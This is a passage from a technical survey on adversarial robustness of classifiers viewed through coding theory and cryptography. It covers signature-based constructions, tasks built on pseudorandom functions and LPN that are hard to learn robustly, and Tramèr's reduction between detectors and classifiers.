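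With more classes, binary inputs cannot all be so far apart. With K equally likely classes, the averaging argument behind the Plotkin bound shows that random examples of different classes differ, on average, in at most a fraction

K / (2(K − 1))

of the positions. Half of this value is the most that any classifier can be expected to withstand:

| Number of classes | Largest average distance | Limit on the error fraction |
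|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.556 | 0.278 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.253 |
| 1,000 | 0.501 | 0.250 |

The limit is strict if each class has a single codeword. At least one pair of codewords is no further apart than the average, so an attacker with a budget slightly above the limit can always confuse those two classes. The attacker can find such a pair by comparing all the pairs, which takes very little time for ten classes. With many inputs per class, the limit is less strict because some pairs may be closer than others, but an attacker whose budget is 10% above the limit still reaches a midpoint for at least 9% of pairs. The computational risk is therefore at least about 4.5%.

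Ordinary codes come very close to these limits. There are 126 ways to split ten classes into two halves of five. Each position of the codeword stands for one split, with a 0 for the classes in one half and a 1 for those in the other. Any two classes are in different halves in 70 of the 126 splits, so their codewords differ in 70 positions, or 5/9 of the total. Repeating each codeword ten times gives ten strings of 1,260 bits, any two of which differ in 700 positions. Choosing the nearest codeword then corrects up to 349 errors, or 27.7% of the bits, against any attacker. Limiting the attacker's computing time could add almost nothing to that percentage.

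These inputs contain only the label, while an input in the codeword task also carries a long message. Over a large alphabet, an input can carry both a repeated label and a long message. If each symbol has 100 bits, the designer can use one of them for a copy of the label and the other 99 for arbitrary content. A majority vote over the label bits is still correct after changes to just under half the symbols, and the inputs carry content at a rate of 0.99. The attacker can ruin much of the content, but a classifier only has to return the label.

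The codeword task has a gap between efficient and unlimited attackers only because its label is a parity of the whole message and the input contains no separate copy of it. A designer who knows in advance which label matters, and can write it into the input, doesn't need cryptography. The code is useful when the designer doesn't know which question the classifier will have to answer. A message of k bits has 2ᵏ possible parities, too many to store a copy of each, so the classifier has to recover the message itself.

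## A classifier that checks a signature protected by a code

Garg and colleagues start from an ordinary classification task, leave its inputs unchanged, and attach a signature and an encoded key to each one, whereas in the codeword task the whole input has to be a codeword. This makes a vulnerable classifier robust against efficient attackers, provided it may reject inputs. They also give a second construction for classifiers that must always answer. Both constructions rely mainly on the signature and require less of the code than the schemes for noisy channels do.

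### A game that anyone can run

In Garg and colleagues' attack game, the attacker does not win if the classifier rejects the altered input. Garg and colleagues point out that when anyone can draw examples and train the classifier in polynomial time, anyone can also take the challenger's role. Someone who claims an attack can then prove it by winning the game at a rate noticeably above the stated risk. Cryptographers call such a security claim falsifiable.

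By default, the attacker can query the classifier but cannot look inside it. The constructions don't depend on this restriction, because their classifiers contain no secrets.

### Signing each input

Suppose a base classifier h mislabels 2% of unaltered inputs, but changing five bits can fool it on 90% of them. A first idea is to use one pair of keys for the whole task. Whoever produces the examples signs each input x and attaches the signature σ. The new classifier checks the signature with the public verification key, rejects the input if the check fails, and otherwise returns h(x).

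An attacker may still find the five bits easily, since h is as fragile as before. But the old signature is not valid for the altered input x′, and the attacker cannot produce a new one. Changing only the signature achieves nothing, because the classifier would still return h(x) or reject.

Garg and colleagues raise two objections to this design. First, the learner needs the verification key, whereas in learning theory it normally gets only examples. If extra information were allowed, one could simply give the learner a robust classifier. Second, only the holder of the signing key can produce new examples, so the public cannot sample from the task.

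They do not discuss another weakness, which is that an attacker could copy a genuine signed example that lies within the budget.

Their solution is to use a new pair of keys for every example:

1. The sampler draws an input x and its label y from the base task.
2. It generates a new pair of keys and signs x, which gives σ.
3. It encodes the verification key with an error-correcting code.
4. It outputs x, σ and the encoded key together as the new input, with the label y. The signing key is not part of the output.

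The new classifier decodes the key and uses it to check the signature on x. It returns h(x) if the signature is valid and rejects the input otherwise. It mislabels 2% of unaltered inputs, exactly as h does.

### The attack that the code blocks

If the verification key were attached without a code, an efficient attacker could generate its own pair of keys, flip the five bits that fool h, sign the result, and overwrite the old signature and verification key with its own. The classifier would find a valid signature and return the wrong label.

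With the code, overwriting the key takes many more changes. Suppose the key has 256 bits, its codeword has 10,000, and the decoder corrects up to 10% errors, or 1,000 flips. As long as the attacker makes no more than 1,000 changes, the classifier recovers the original key, and a signature made with any other key fails the check. If signatures also have 256 bits, the possible attacks compare as follows:

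| Attack | Flips in x | Flips in the signature | Flips in the key | Total | Can an efficient attacker do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forge a signature under the original key | 5 | up to 256 | 0 | at most 261 | No |
| Swap in another key, without a code | 5 | up to 256 | up to 256 | at most 517 | Yes |
| Swap in another key, with the code | 5 | up to 256 | more than 1,000 | more than 1,000 | Only with a larger budget |

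An attacker with unlimited computing time doesn't need the key. It finds the five flips, tries signatures until one passes the check, and writes that one in. With a budget of 261 flips, it fools the new classifier on the same 90% of inputs as before. An efficient attacker, even with 1,000 flips, succeeds on little more than the 2% of inputs that h mislabels anyway.

The code guarantees the figure of 1,000, but swapping in a different key would usually take more flips. Codewords for two unrelated keys typically differ in about half their bits, here 5,000. The attacker has to bring the key field within 1,000 bits of the new key's codeword, which takes about 4,000 flips.

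### Turning a successful attack into a forgery

The proof follows the pattern of the signature scheme for noisy channels. Suppose an efficient attacker with a budget of 1,000 flips wins noticeably more than 2% of the time. A forger who receives a verification key, and may ask for one signature, can use this attacker:

1. The forger draws an input x from the base task and asks for a signature on it.
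2. It encodes the verification key, assembles the complete input, and passes it to the attacker with the label.
3. It takes the altered x′ and σ′ from the attacker's answer and outputs them.

The attacker's changes cannot affect the decoded key, so if the classifier does not reject the altered input, σ′ must be a valid signature on x′ under the original key. When x′ differs from x, the forger has a valid signature on a text that nobody signed. When x′ equals x, the classifier returns h(x), which is wrong only 2% of the time. The attacker's chance of winning is at most 2% plus the negligible chance of a forgery.

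The forger must also answer the attacker's queries and supply more examples. It can do both if h and the sampler for the base task run in polynomial time. Since each key signs only one input, a one-time signature scheme is enough.

The gap between the two attackers widens as the code gets longer. The efficient attacker's budget grows in proportion to the code length n, while the signature's length can grow as slowly as a power of log n. Signatures that short require a stronger assumption than usual: that there are one-way functions that take exponential time to invert.

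The earlier attack by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody on product distributions does not apply to the signed inputs, even if the base inputs come from such a distribution. The signature depends on x and on the key, so the parts of the signed input do not vary independently. The attack may well find a change to x that fools h, but it does not provide a signature for the changed input.

### Correction is more than this classifier needs

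Because the classifier may reject inputs, it could skip error correction and reject every input whose key field is not an exact codeword. A code that always corrects 1,000 errors has a minimum distance of at least 2,001, so an attacker would need at least 2,001 flips to replace one key with another. The same code would then protect against 2,000 flips instead of 1,000.

This change would lose little, because a single flip in x already makes the signature invalid and the classifier rejects nearly every altered input. An attacker can force a rejection with one flip, which does not count as a win in the game but could matter a good deal in practice.

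### A classifier that must always answer

Garg and colleagues give the example of a system that reads traffic signs and has to choose a label even when the input looks suspicious. For this case they designed a task with two equally likely labels, in which the label depends on whether the attached signature is valid:

```
label 1    [x]    σ σ σ ... σ    [key]    σ is a valid signature on x
label 0    [x]    r r r ... r    [key]    r is random and not a valid signature
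```

The square brackets stand for encoding. The sampler encodes x and the verification key into n bits each, and repeats the string in the middle n times. The classifier decodes x and the key, then checks every copy of the middle string. It outputs 1 if at least one copy is a valid signature and 0 otherwise.

If there were only one copy of the signature, an attacker could turn a 1 into a 0 by flipping one of its bits. With 10,000 copies, the attacker has to damage every copy, which takes at least 10,000 flips. The string x also needs a code, because one uncorrected flip in x would make all the copies invalid.

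To turn a 0 into a 1, the attacker needs only one valid copy, but creating it means forging a signature without having seen any under that key. An efficient attacker limited to 1,000 flips therefore has a negligible chance of causing an error in either direction.

An attacker with unlimited computing time finds a valid signature by exhaustive search and writes it over one of the copies, which takes at most 256 flips. This attack succeeds on every input with label 0. Inputs with label 1 remain safe at this budget, so the classifier's adversarial risk is exactly 1/2, the same as for random guessing.

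The budgets look less impressive as shares of the input. With 256-bit signatures, the full input has 2,580,000 bits, so a budget of 1,000 bits is about 0.04% of it. This share tends to zero as n grows, because the signatures get longer too.

### Majority voting removes the gap

The unlimited attack succeeds because the classifier accepts any valid copy, even if the other 9,999 copies differ from it. Garg and colleagues do not consider the obvious alternative of taking a majority vote over the copies.

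For each of the 256 bit positions, the classifier takes the most common value across all 10,000 copies. An attacker with 1,000 flips can change any one position in at most 1,000 copies, so at least 9,000 still hold the original bit, and the vote always recovers the original string. The classifier also recovers x and the key, because neither codeword can contain more than 1,000 errors. It then checks the recovered string once, answering 1 if the string is a valid signature on x and 0 otherwise.

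This classifier is always right within the budget of 1,000 flips, however much computing power the attacker has. If the attacker forges a valid signature and writes it over one copy, the other copies outvote it. Repetition is a simple error-correcting code, and the new classifier decodes it by the usual majority vote. It is also faster than the original because it checks one signature instead of 10,000.

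The theorem about the original classifier is still correct, and it shows that limiting the attacker's computing time can matter a great deal for a particular classifier. But it doesn't establish that the task requires such a limit, because an equally practical classifier is robust without one. A separation for the task itself would have to cover other classifiers too.

### From one classifier to every efficient learner

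For the construction that may reject, whether a better classifier exists depends on the base task. An unlimited attacker can replace the signature, and the key was chosen independently of x, so neither helps a classifier work out the original label. If the base task has a robust classifier, it can replace h and ignore the rest of the input.

Garg and colleagues therefore add a corollary that starts from a base task no efficient learner can learn robustly. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) described such a task in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, and *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* uses the same trick. One extra coordinate reveals the label, which is cryptographically hidden in the other coordinates. A learner can easily find that coordinate, but an attacker can overwrite it, and then no efficient learner can do much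 better than guessing.

Adding signatures and encoded keys to this base task gives a new task with two properties:

- Every classifier that an efficient learner produces is vulnerable to an attacker with unlimited computing time, who overwrites the revealing coordinate and forges a signature.
- The classifier that reads the revealing coordinate and checks the signature withstands every efficient attacker, up to the code's limit.

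This result is stronger than the theorem about a single classifier, because no efficient learner can remove the gap by finding a better classifier. The second classifier is also easy to learn. An efficient learner can therefore achieve robustness against efficient attackers on this task, but not against unlimited ones.

Garg and colleagues state that the unlimited attacker succeeds against every efficient learner with probability close to 1. That cannot be right for tasks with two equally likely labels, because a classifier that always answers 0 is wrong only half the time. For these base tasks the bound should be about 1/2, which still means the learner does no better than guessing.

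The corollary leaves open the possibility that a robust classifier exists but cannot be found efficiently. A much simpler base task, which Garg and colleagues do not mention, rules out even that. Let the inputs be random strings, and let the label be the first bit. The unlimited attacker flips the first bit, finds the signing keys that match the verification key, picks one at random as the sampler might have done, and signs the altered string with it. The attack flips at most 257 bits.

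The result has the same distribution as a genuine input, but the opposite label. A classifier that is right on a share s of genuine inputs is therefore wrong on a share s of altered ones. It is also wrong, or rejects, on the other 1 − s of genuine inputs, where the attacker can win by changing nothing. The larger of s and 1 − s is at least 1/2, so every classifier, including those that reject, has an adversarial risk of at least 1/2. The classifier that reads the first bit and checks the signature still has negligible computational risk up to 1,000 flips.

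As on the codeword task, the attack changes the true label, so it succeeds only under the definition that still counts the original label as correct. In the tasks behind the corollary, overwriting the revealing coordinate leaves the true label unchanged, and the attack succeeds under the other definitions too.

### What these classifiers borrow from coding theory

The work of Garg and colleagues resembles that of Micali and colleagues mainly in its reduction, in which a successful attack produces a forged signature. Garg and colleagues use an ordinary code, and their decoder stays within the classical limit. In the example it corrects an error rate of 10%, while binary codes of positive rate can correct almost 25% against an unbounded channel.

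Micali and colleagues get past that limit by using the signature to choose from a decoder's list, but list decoding would not help in the same way here. If an attacker moved the encoded key halfway towards the codeword of the attacker's own key, both keys would be on the list, and the attacker's signature would be valid under the attacker's key. The receiver in the coding scheme would discard such a candidate because it has an error-free copy of the sender's key, but the classifier has only the key that comes with the input.

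The signed task does overcome the fragility of h. Without the signature, five flips fool h. With it, a computationally unlimited attacker can succeed with 261 flips, but an efficient attacker fails with up to 1,000. Someone or something, such as a camera, has to sign the input and encode the key before the attack, but doesn't need to know the label or keep a secret afterwards.

Since nobody keeps the signing key, a valid signature doesn't show who produced the input. An attacker who may replace the whole input can generate new keys and sign anything. The signature only ties x to a key that an attacker can't replace without making many changes to the input.

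A hash could probably do the same job more simply. The sampler would attach a random seed and the hash of x under that seed, both encoded. The classifier would decode them and reject any x whose hash did not match. With the hash functions from Silbak and Wichs's randomised codes, this version would need no stronger assumption than signatures do.

### Why a gap requires hard problems

Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose that the task is easy to sample, the learner is efficient, and unlimited attackers succeed noticeably more often than efficient ones. Then NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, contains problems that are hard on average, not just in rare cases. To show this, they train a classifier, draw a labelled input, and write the question "is there a misclassified input within the budget?" as a logical formula. A solution to the formula is a successful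 attack. If unlimited attackers succeed 90% of the time and efficient ones 2%, then 90% of these formulas have solutions, but efficient algorithms find them for only 2%. Combining many formulas gives puzzles that almost always have solutions, which efficient algorithms almost never find. This does not give a one-way function, which would require a way to generate each puzzle together with its solution.

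Average-case hardness is a much stronger requirement than worst-case hardness. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network, a common type of neural network, has a misclassified input within a given distance. If P differs from NP, some networks and inputs are therefore hard to attack, but the ones people train may be easy. When Marro and Lombardi ran seven standard attacks on small image classifiers and kept the best result for each input, the changes were on average only 2% to 5% larger than the smallest possible, so worst-case hardness gave these networks almost no protection. A signature scheme is hard to break for nearly every key, which is why Garg and colleagues can rely on it for inputs drawn at random.

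## Tasks where a code makes robustness possible but hard to reach

Problems that are hard on average can also hurt the defender. In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan built tasks for which a robust classifier exists, but the defender lacks the computing time to run it or to learn it from examples. The attacker needs hardly any computing time, because it only overwrites a single bit on some of these tasks and flips bits at random on others.

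Degwekar and colleagues call a classifier robust if, for at least 99% of the inputs in each class, it gives the right label to every string within the budget. They say that efficient robust classification fails only if one efficient attacker, fixed in advance, can alter the inputs so that no efficient classifier (or none that an efficient learner can produce) labels them noticeably better than a coin toss.

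### A secret rule behind an error-correcting code

The simplest construction uses a pseudorandom function F_k, where k is a secret key. Anyone with the key can compute the bit F_k(x) for any string x, but no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish these bits from coin tosses. Such functions exist if one-way functions exist.

To produce an example, the sampler draws a random x, encodes it together with one more bit, and writes the label in front:

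- Class 0: the bit 0, followed by Encode(x, F_k(x)).
- Class 1: the bit 1, followed by Encode(x, 1 − F_k(x)).

In a toy version, x has two bits, the code sends every bit three times, and F_k(10) = 1. The attacker changes two bits of an input from class 1:

```
                    label bit    x = 10     last bit
class 0             0            111 000    111
class 1             1            111 000    000
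class 1, altered    0            111 010    000        2 changes
```

A classifier that reads the label bit is always right on unaltered inputs, but here it outputs 0. A classifier with the key ignores the label bit and decodes the rest by majority vote, which gives x = 10 and a last bit of 0. F_k(10) is 1, the opposite of the last bit, so the input belongs to class 1.

A learner without the key can decode the altered input just as easily, but it needs F_k(10) to interpret the result. In the toy version it would soon have this value, because x has only four possible values and every labelled example reveals F_k at one of them. If x has 255 bits, the learner will almost never see the same x twice.

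The proof turns a good learner into a predictor for F_k. Suppose a learner's classifier is right on 60% of the inputs whose label bit the attacker has set to 0. The predictor queries F_k at many random points, builds labelled examples from the results, and trains the classifier on them. For a new x, it picks a random bit c, encodes (x, c), puts a 0 in front, and runs the classifier. If the classifier outputs 0, the predictor guesses that F_k(x) = c; otherwise it guesses the opposite. It is right 60% of the time, whereas no predictor can predict a truly random function at a new point more than half the time. The predictor would therefore distinguish F_k from a random function, which contradicts the assumption.

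The formal theorem uses a code that corrects errors in an eighth of its bits, and longer codes allow any fraction below 1/4. The midpoint attack on independently drawn examples shows that the fraction cannot be raised to nearly 1/2, although Degwekar and colleagues remark, without writing out a construction, that list decoding and a longer pseudorandom output would do so. Inputs from opposite classes look to any efficient test like codewords of random messages, which differ in at most about half their bits on average. If an adversary can change 30% of the bits, at least one pair in six therefore has a midpoint that can be reached from both inputs, so no classifier can be right on 99% of both classes, even with the key.

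### What the code changed

The first tasks where robustness was possible but hard to reach used no error-correcting code. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) constructed two distributions that differ from a high-dimensional Gaussian only along a few random directions. The two are well separated along those directions, but many of their moments match the Gaussian's. They proved that robust learning takes exponentially many steps for any algorithm that uses the data only through approximate averages. This covers many standard methods, including gradient descent, but not all.

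Later the same year, Bubeck and colleagues, joined by Yin Tat Lee, replaced this restriction on the learner with a cryptographic assumption. They began with a pseudorandom generator that stretches n/2 random bits to n bits. One class consists of the generator's outputs, and the other consists of random strings. No efficient classifier can distinguish the two classes, even without an attacker.

A classifier with unlimited computing power can tell outputs from random strings even after some bits are flipped, because the outputs are so rare. For n = 1,000 there are 2⁵⁰⁰ outputs, and each has about 2⁴⁶⁵ strings within 100 flips of it. Together these make up at most about one string in 2³⁵, so a random string is almost never that close. The classifier can therefore check whether its input is within 50 flips of some output, and it will be right after any 50 flips.

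To get a robust classifier that is also efficient, Bubeck and colleagues used the Blum–Blum–Shub generator, which works with square roots modulo N, a product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can recompute the output from the seed, which is part of the input, and check that the rest of the input matches. The input looks random to everyone else, assuming that certain squares modulo N are hard to tell from non-squares (the quadratic residuosity assumption). The extra coordinate described earlier reveals the label, so learning is easy when there is no attacker.

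Bubeck and colleagues stated that this efficient classifier tolerates changes to a constant fraction of the input. Degwekar and colleagues found that the argument works only for a constant number of flipped bits. The primes help to check an intact string but not to repair a damaged one, so the classifier has to try every possible set of flips. A string of 1,000 bits has about 170 million sets of three flips, which is manageable, but about 3 × 10²³ sets of ten, which is too many to try. Whether the primes allow a faster repair is an open problem, apparently related to older questions in computational number theory.

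Encoding the string with an ordinary error-correcting code solves the problem. The classifier decodes the input, which removes the attacker's changes, then uses the primes on the intact string. The tolerance rises from a few bits to a constant fraction of the input. The version with F_k achieves this too and needs only one-way functions instead of a specific assumption about numbers.

### Tasks that no efficient classifier can solve

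With F_k, the learner needs only a short key to classify robustly. Degwekar and colleagues remove this possibility by replacing F_k with a function g that no polynomial-size program computes noticeably better than guessing. Almost every function from n bits to one bit is this hard to compute, because there are far more such functions than short programs, so the result needs no unproven assumption. An efficient classifier can still recover x by decoding the altered input, but it cannot compute g(x). A classifier with unlimited computation can do both, and it tolerates errors in an eighth of the bits.

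The sampler also has to compute g, so nobody could efficiently produce examples of this task. A second version uses a one-way permutation f (a one-way function that rearranges the n-bit strings) and a bit b(z) that is easy to compute from z but infeasible to predict from f(z). The sampler picks z first and encodes f(z) together with b(z) or its opposite, so it never has to invert f, as a robust classifier must.

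### Codes that are hard to decode

In the constructions so far, anyone can decode the inputs, but the message is hard to interpret. Degwekar and colleagues also give tasks in which decoding itself is hard.

The task uses n random strings of 8n bits each, and the codewords are all the sums of these strings modulo 2. An input of class 0 is a random codeword, and an input of class 1 is a random codeword with every bit flipped. A learner can solve linear equations to find an odd-sized set of positions in which every codeword has an even number of 1s. Flipping every bit makes that number odd, so the learner can tell the class by checking whether the number of 1s in those positions is even or odd.

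This method fails under noise. A set found in this way typically contains about half of all positions, so after a few dozen random flips the count is about as likely to be odd as even. Under the learning parity with noise (LPN) assumption, the binary counterpart of LWE, no efficient method does much better. Even given a description of a random code, no efficient method can distinguish a codeword with random flips from a random string. Noisy codewords with every bit flipped then look random too, so no efficient method can tell the two classes apart.

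Suppose the attacker flips a random 10% of the bits. The inputs of opposite classes almost always differ in at least about 29% of positions, so an unlimited classifier that looks for the nearest codeword is still right. (The formal theorem sets the budget at 25%, which is too high, because about half of all pairs then have a midpoint within reach. The 10% comes from the paper's overview.)

If LPN is hard, an efficient learner cannot find a robust classifier. An efficient one might still exist, such as a short decoding program that takes very long to find. To rule this out, Degwekar and colleagues assume that LPN remains hard with preprocessing. In this setting, an algorithm with unlimited computing time first analyses the code and writes down a polynomial amount of advice, and an efficient algorithm then tries to recognise noisy codewords using that advice. Any efficient robust classifier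 would itself be such advice, so under this assumption none exists. Jehoshua Bruck and Moni Naor proved in 1990 that decoding with preprocessing is NP-hard in the worst case, but its hardness for random codes is only a conjecture.

### Planting a trapdoor in the code

At lower noise levels, the designer can create a code together with a trapdoor, extra information that makes decoding easy. The trapdoor is a list of n small parity checks. Each check is a set of positions in which every codeword has an even number of 1s. The number of positions in each set is odd and about √n/3. Small checks are useful because a few flips miss most of them.

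To hide these small checks, the designer publishes n random checks, adds a random combination of them to each small check, and publishes the results too. Under the LPN assumption, the full list of 2n checks looks completely random. The codewords are the 8n-bit strings that satisfy all 2n checks, and class 1 again consists of codewords with every bit flipped.

For n = 10,000, an input has 80,000 bits and each of the 10,000 small checks covers 31 positions. The classifier counts how many of them fail. An unaltered input fails none in class 0 and all of them in class 1. Almost certainly, no position belongs to more than 31 small checks, so an attacker with 100 flips can change the outcome of at most 3,100. At most 3,100 checks then fail in class 0 and at least 6,900 in class 1, and a cut-off at 5,000 separates the classes. (The published proof puts the cut-off at n, here 10,000, which would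 assign every input to class 0.)

A learner sees only codewords and their complements. It can recover the code from these, but not the small checks. If the attacker flips 31 random bits, no efficiently learned classifier does better than guessing.

In the LPN task, unlike the one with F_k, the learner can generate new labeled examples of both classes by adding up codewords it has seen, so it can model the unaltered data about as well as possible. The label is also spread over the whole input instead of sitting in one bit, and the noise itself makes the task hard. Degwekar and colleagues therefore consider the LPN task more natural, though they admit that this is subjective.

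The classifier relies on a stronger assumption and tolerates a much smaller fraction of flipped bits. It withstands 100 flips in 80,000 bits, or 0.125%, and this fraction shrinks as n grows, whereas a decoder with unlimited computation would withstand a constant fraction.

A similar construction from LWE uses numbers modulo q instead of bits and lets the attacker shift every number slightly, which is closer to the usual attacks on images. In class 1, the sampler adds q/2 to every number. With n = 1,000 and q = 10⁹, the classifier with the trapdoor tolerates shifts of up to about 7,800. If LWE remains hard with preprocessing, no efficient classifier works under random shifts of up to 100 million.

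### When the time limit binds the defender

The table sets out how many changes each task allows and who can classify correctly in spite of them.

| Task | Changes tolerated | Who can tolerate them | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blum–Blum–Shub generator, no code | A constant number of bits | Whoever knows the primes | Quadratic residuosity |
| Pseudorandom function and code | Any fraction below 25% | Whoever knows the key | One-way functions |
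| Irregular function and code | 12.5% | Only an unlimited classifier | None |
| One-way permutation and code | 12.5% | Only an unlimited classifier | One-way permutations |
| Random linear code | 10% | Only an unlimited classifier | LPN with preprocessing |
| Linear code with planted checks | √n of 8n bits | Whoever knows the small checks | LPN at low noise |

An easily decoded code guarantees that a robust classifier exists, because the message survives every attack within the budget. This holds however much computing time the attacker has, but only within the classical limit of 1/4. A random linear code also guarantees that a robust classifier exists, because its codewords are far apart, but the code is so hard to decode that the classifier can't feasibly be obtained.

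In codes for bounded channels, the channel always faces the hard computational problem. It would have to forge a signature or find a hash collision, while the decoder only has to check a signature or hash. In these tasks, the classifier faces the hard problem, and the attacker needs only a few coin tosses. Limiting the attacker to polynomial time therefore does not help the defender.

Much of the difference comes from who holds the secret key. In Lipton's scheme, the sender and receiver share a key that the channel lacks. In the task with F_k, only the sampler has the key, so the classifier lacks it, as Lipton's channel does. If the sampler published the key, anyone could run the robust classifier, and letting the attacker know the key too would do no harm. Silbak and Wichs use the LWE assumption to build a binary code that bounded channels cannot defeat, while Degwekar and colleagues use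 the same assumption to build a task that efficient learners cannot learn robustly.

### What such a task would imply

All of these tasks are artificial. Degwekar and colleagues argue that natural tasks are unlikely to behave the same way, because any such task could be used to build cryptography. Suppose that examples are easy to sample, that a robust classifier exists, and that a single efficient attacker can keep every efficient learner's accuracy at or below 60%. Then the attacker's altered inputs from class 0 and class 1 form two distributions that the robust classifier can tell apart but efficient algorithms mostly cannot. By a standard theorem, any such pair can be used to construct a one-way function.

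Some tasks come close to public-key encryption. A bit is encrypted by drawing an input from the corresponding class and letting the attacker alter it, and the robust classifier decrypts the result. The security proof for the planted checks is the same as for an encryption scheme that Michael Alekhnovich published in 2003. Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising if photographs gave rise to encryption schemes. They suggest that if a natural task has a robust classifier, there is probably also an efficient way to learn it that researchers have not yet found.

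The theorem offers limited reassurance because it requires a single attacker that works against every classifier. Attacks on real models usually compute a separate change for each model, and Degwekar and colleagues say they do not know how to obtain one-way functions from such attackers. An image task could therefore be hard to learn robustly without yielding any cryptography.

In the task with F_k, the learner has enough data to identify the key but cannot search through all 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn proved that the number of examples needed by a learner with unlimited computation grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers. Here, each labelled example rules out about half of the wrong keys, so somewhat more than 256 examples identify a 256-bit key.

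### Later work on noise and on Gaussian data

*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) studies corrupted training data using a code that is hard to decode. Under malicious noise, the attacker can replace only randomly selected training examples, while under nasty noise the attacker chooses which ones to replace. If one-way functions exist, then for any constant r, some task can be learned efficiently with malicious noise at some rate η but not with nasty noise at rate η/r. The learner must recover a secret key from an encoded copy in the data. Malicious noise in effect erases symbols of this copy, which the code can withstand, while nasty noise flips them. A code that can always fill in d − 1 missing symbols can in principle correct about half as many flips, so making r larger than two requires list decoding.

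Other recent work shows that these obstacles disappear for some kinds of data. In *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026) studied inputs from a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, with labelling rules for which a random input lies within distance r of the class boundary with probability at most Kr, for every r. Their algorithm learns a classifier whose error is within ε of the best such rule's, and for which the probability of lying that close to the boundary is at most a constant times Kr. For fixed K and ε, the algorithm runs in time polynomial in d. Every rule of this kind therefore has an efficient robust approximation that an efficient learner can find. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) gave a similar result for rules with a flat boundary.

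The algorithm fits a polynomial to the labels. Computing how much a polynomial can change within distance r of a point is NP-hard in general, so Lange and colleagues add one more variable and constrain the polynomial's slopes. For all but a few inputs, the polynomial's values when the new variable is set to r and −r then approximately bound the values it takes within distance r of the input.

The result covers only small changes. A typical Gaussian input in 10,000 dimensions has length 100, while the guarantee is meaningful only for r below 1/K, which is at most 1. Codewords allow much larger changes because the space between them is empty, but this also means a designer can label each codeword independently of its neighbours. Lange and colleagues point out that if exponentially many codewords have arbitrary labels, a robust classifier exists, but a learner may need exponentially many examples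 to find it, even with unlimited computing time.

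## Rejecting a corrupted input instead of classifying it

When a robust classifier is out of reach, one could settle for a detector, a classifier that may also reject an input as altered. Coding theory suggests that detection is easier, but only by a factor of two in the number of errors. For example, a code of length 1,000 with minimum distance 101 can detect 100 errors or correct 50. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) showed that the same factor applies to classifiers when nobody's computing time is limited. If the attacker's time is limited, the factor can be much larger.

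### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr calls a detector robust on an input x, with budget b, if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every input within distance b of x. As in Garg and colleagues' attack game, rejecting x itself counts as an error. From any such detector one can build a classifier that always answers and is robust on the same inputs with budget b/2. It handles a received input z as follows:

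1. It runs the detector on z. If the detector returns a label, the classifier outputs that label.
2. If the detector rejects z, the classifier searches the inputs within distance b/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and outputs that input's label.
3. If the search finds nothing, it outputs a random label.

With the code that sends every bit three times, the detector accepts only 000 and 111, and it is robust with b = 2. Suppose the sender transmits 000 and 010 arrives:

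```
received        0 1 0     rejected
one change      1 1 0     rejected
                0 0 0     accepted, label 0
                0 1 1     rejected
```

The search returns 0, as a majority vote would. Tramèr describes the construction as analogous to nearest-codeword decoding, with clean inputs in place of codewords.

The proof takes an input x on which the detector is robust, and a z within b/2 of it. If the detector accepts z, it labels z correctly, because z is within b of x. If it rejects z, the search for an accepted input within b/2 of z will succeed, because x is one. The search may find a different accepted input x′, but x′ is within b/2 of z and z is within b/2 of x. By the triangle inequality, x′ is then within b of x, so the detector labels it correctly too. The argument works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The size of a sticker placed on an image does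 not, so the theorem doesn't cover sticker attacks.

A similar construction turns a classifier that is robust with budget b/2 into a detector with budget b. The detector rejects an input z if any input within b/2 of z gets a different label from z. If it accepted a corrupted version z of a clean input x with the wrong label, the midpoint between x and z would also have the wrong label. This is impossible if the classifier is robust at x, because the midpoint is within b/2 of x. However, the detector also rejects clean inputs that have a misclassified neighbour within b/2.

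### Why the search is slow

A string of 10,000 bits has about 8 × 10¹⁷ neighbours that differ from it in exactly five bits. When the detector is a neural network, finding a neighbour it accepts is a non-convex optimisation problem, which nobody knows how to solve efficiently in general. The construction needs no extra training data, however, because it uses the finished detector and does all its additional computation when an input arrives.

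Tramèr left open whether an efficient version of the reduction exists and thought it implausible. If LPN is hard, the random linear codes of Degwekar and colleagues rule out an efficient reduction that works for every task. In their task, a learner can efficiently recover the code from examples and accept only exact codewords (class 0) and their exact complements (class 1). This detector is robust to flips of up to about 28% of the bits, because inputs of opposite classes differ in more bits than that. An efficient reduction would turn it into an efficient classifier that tolerates flips of 14% of the bits, but if LPN is hard, no efficient learner can find a classifier that tolerates even 10% flipped at random.

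### What published detectors claimed

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors for images. If a detector has 75% accuracy with budget b, the theorem implies that some slow classifier has 75% accuracy with budget b/2. For 12 of the 14 detectors, this implied classifier was more robust than any classifier known at the time. One detector from 2019 had a claimed accuracy of at least 75% at a distance of 2.9 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The best known classifier had 30% accuracy at half that distance.

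Another detector, for handwritten digits, was claimed to be robust to changes larger than the average distance between an image and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes that large can usually turn one digit into another.

Tramèr concluded that these papers either contained an unnoticed breakthrough in robust classification or overstated their results, and thought the second more likely. Most had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, not attacks designed to evade detection, and stronger attacks later broke several of the detectors.

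The theorem alone does not show that the claims were wrong. That conclusion also depends on the assumption that slow classifiers are about as hard to build as fast ones. There is some evidence for this assumption in the case of images. Training on adversarial examples had already produced networks that classified all their CIFAR-10 training images correctly under attack, so the limit seemed to be data rather than computing time. The assumption is false for the linear-code task, and Tramèr acknowledges that such artificial tasks are exceptions.

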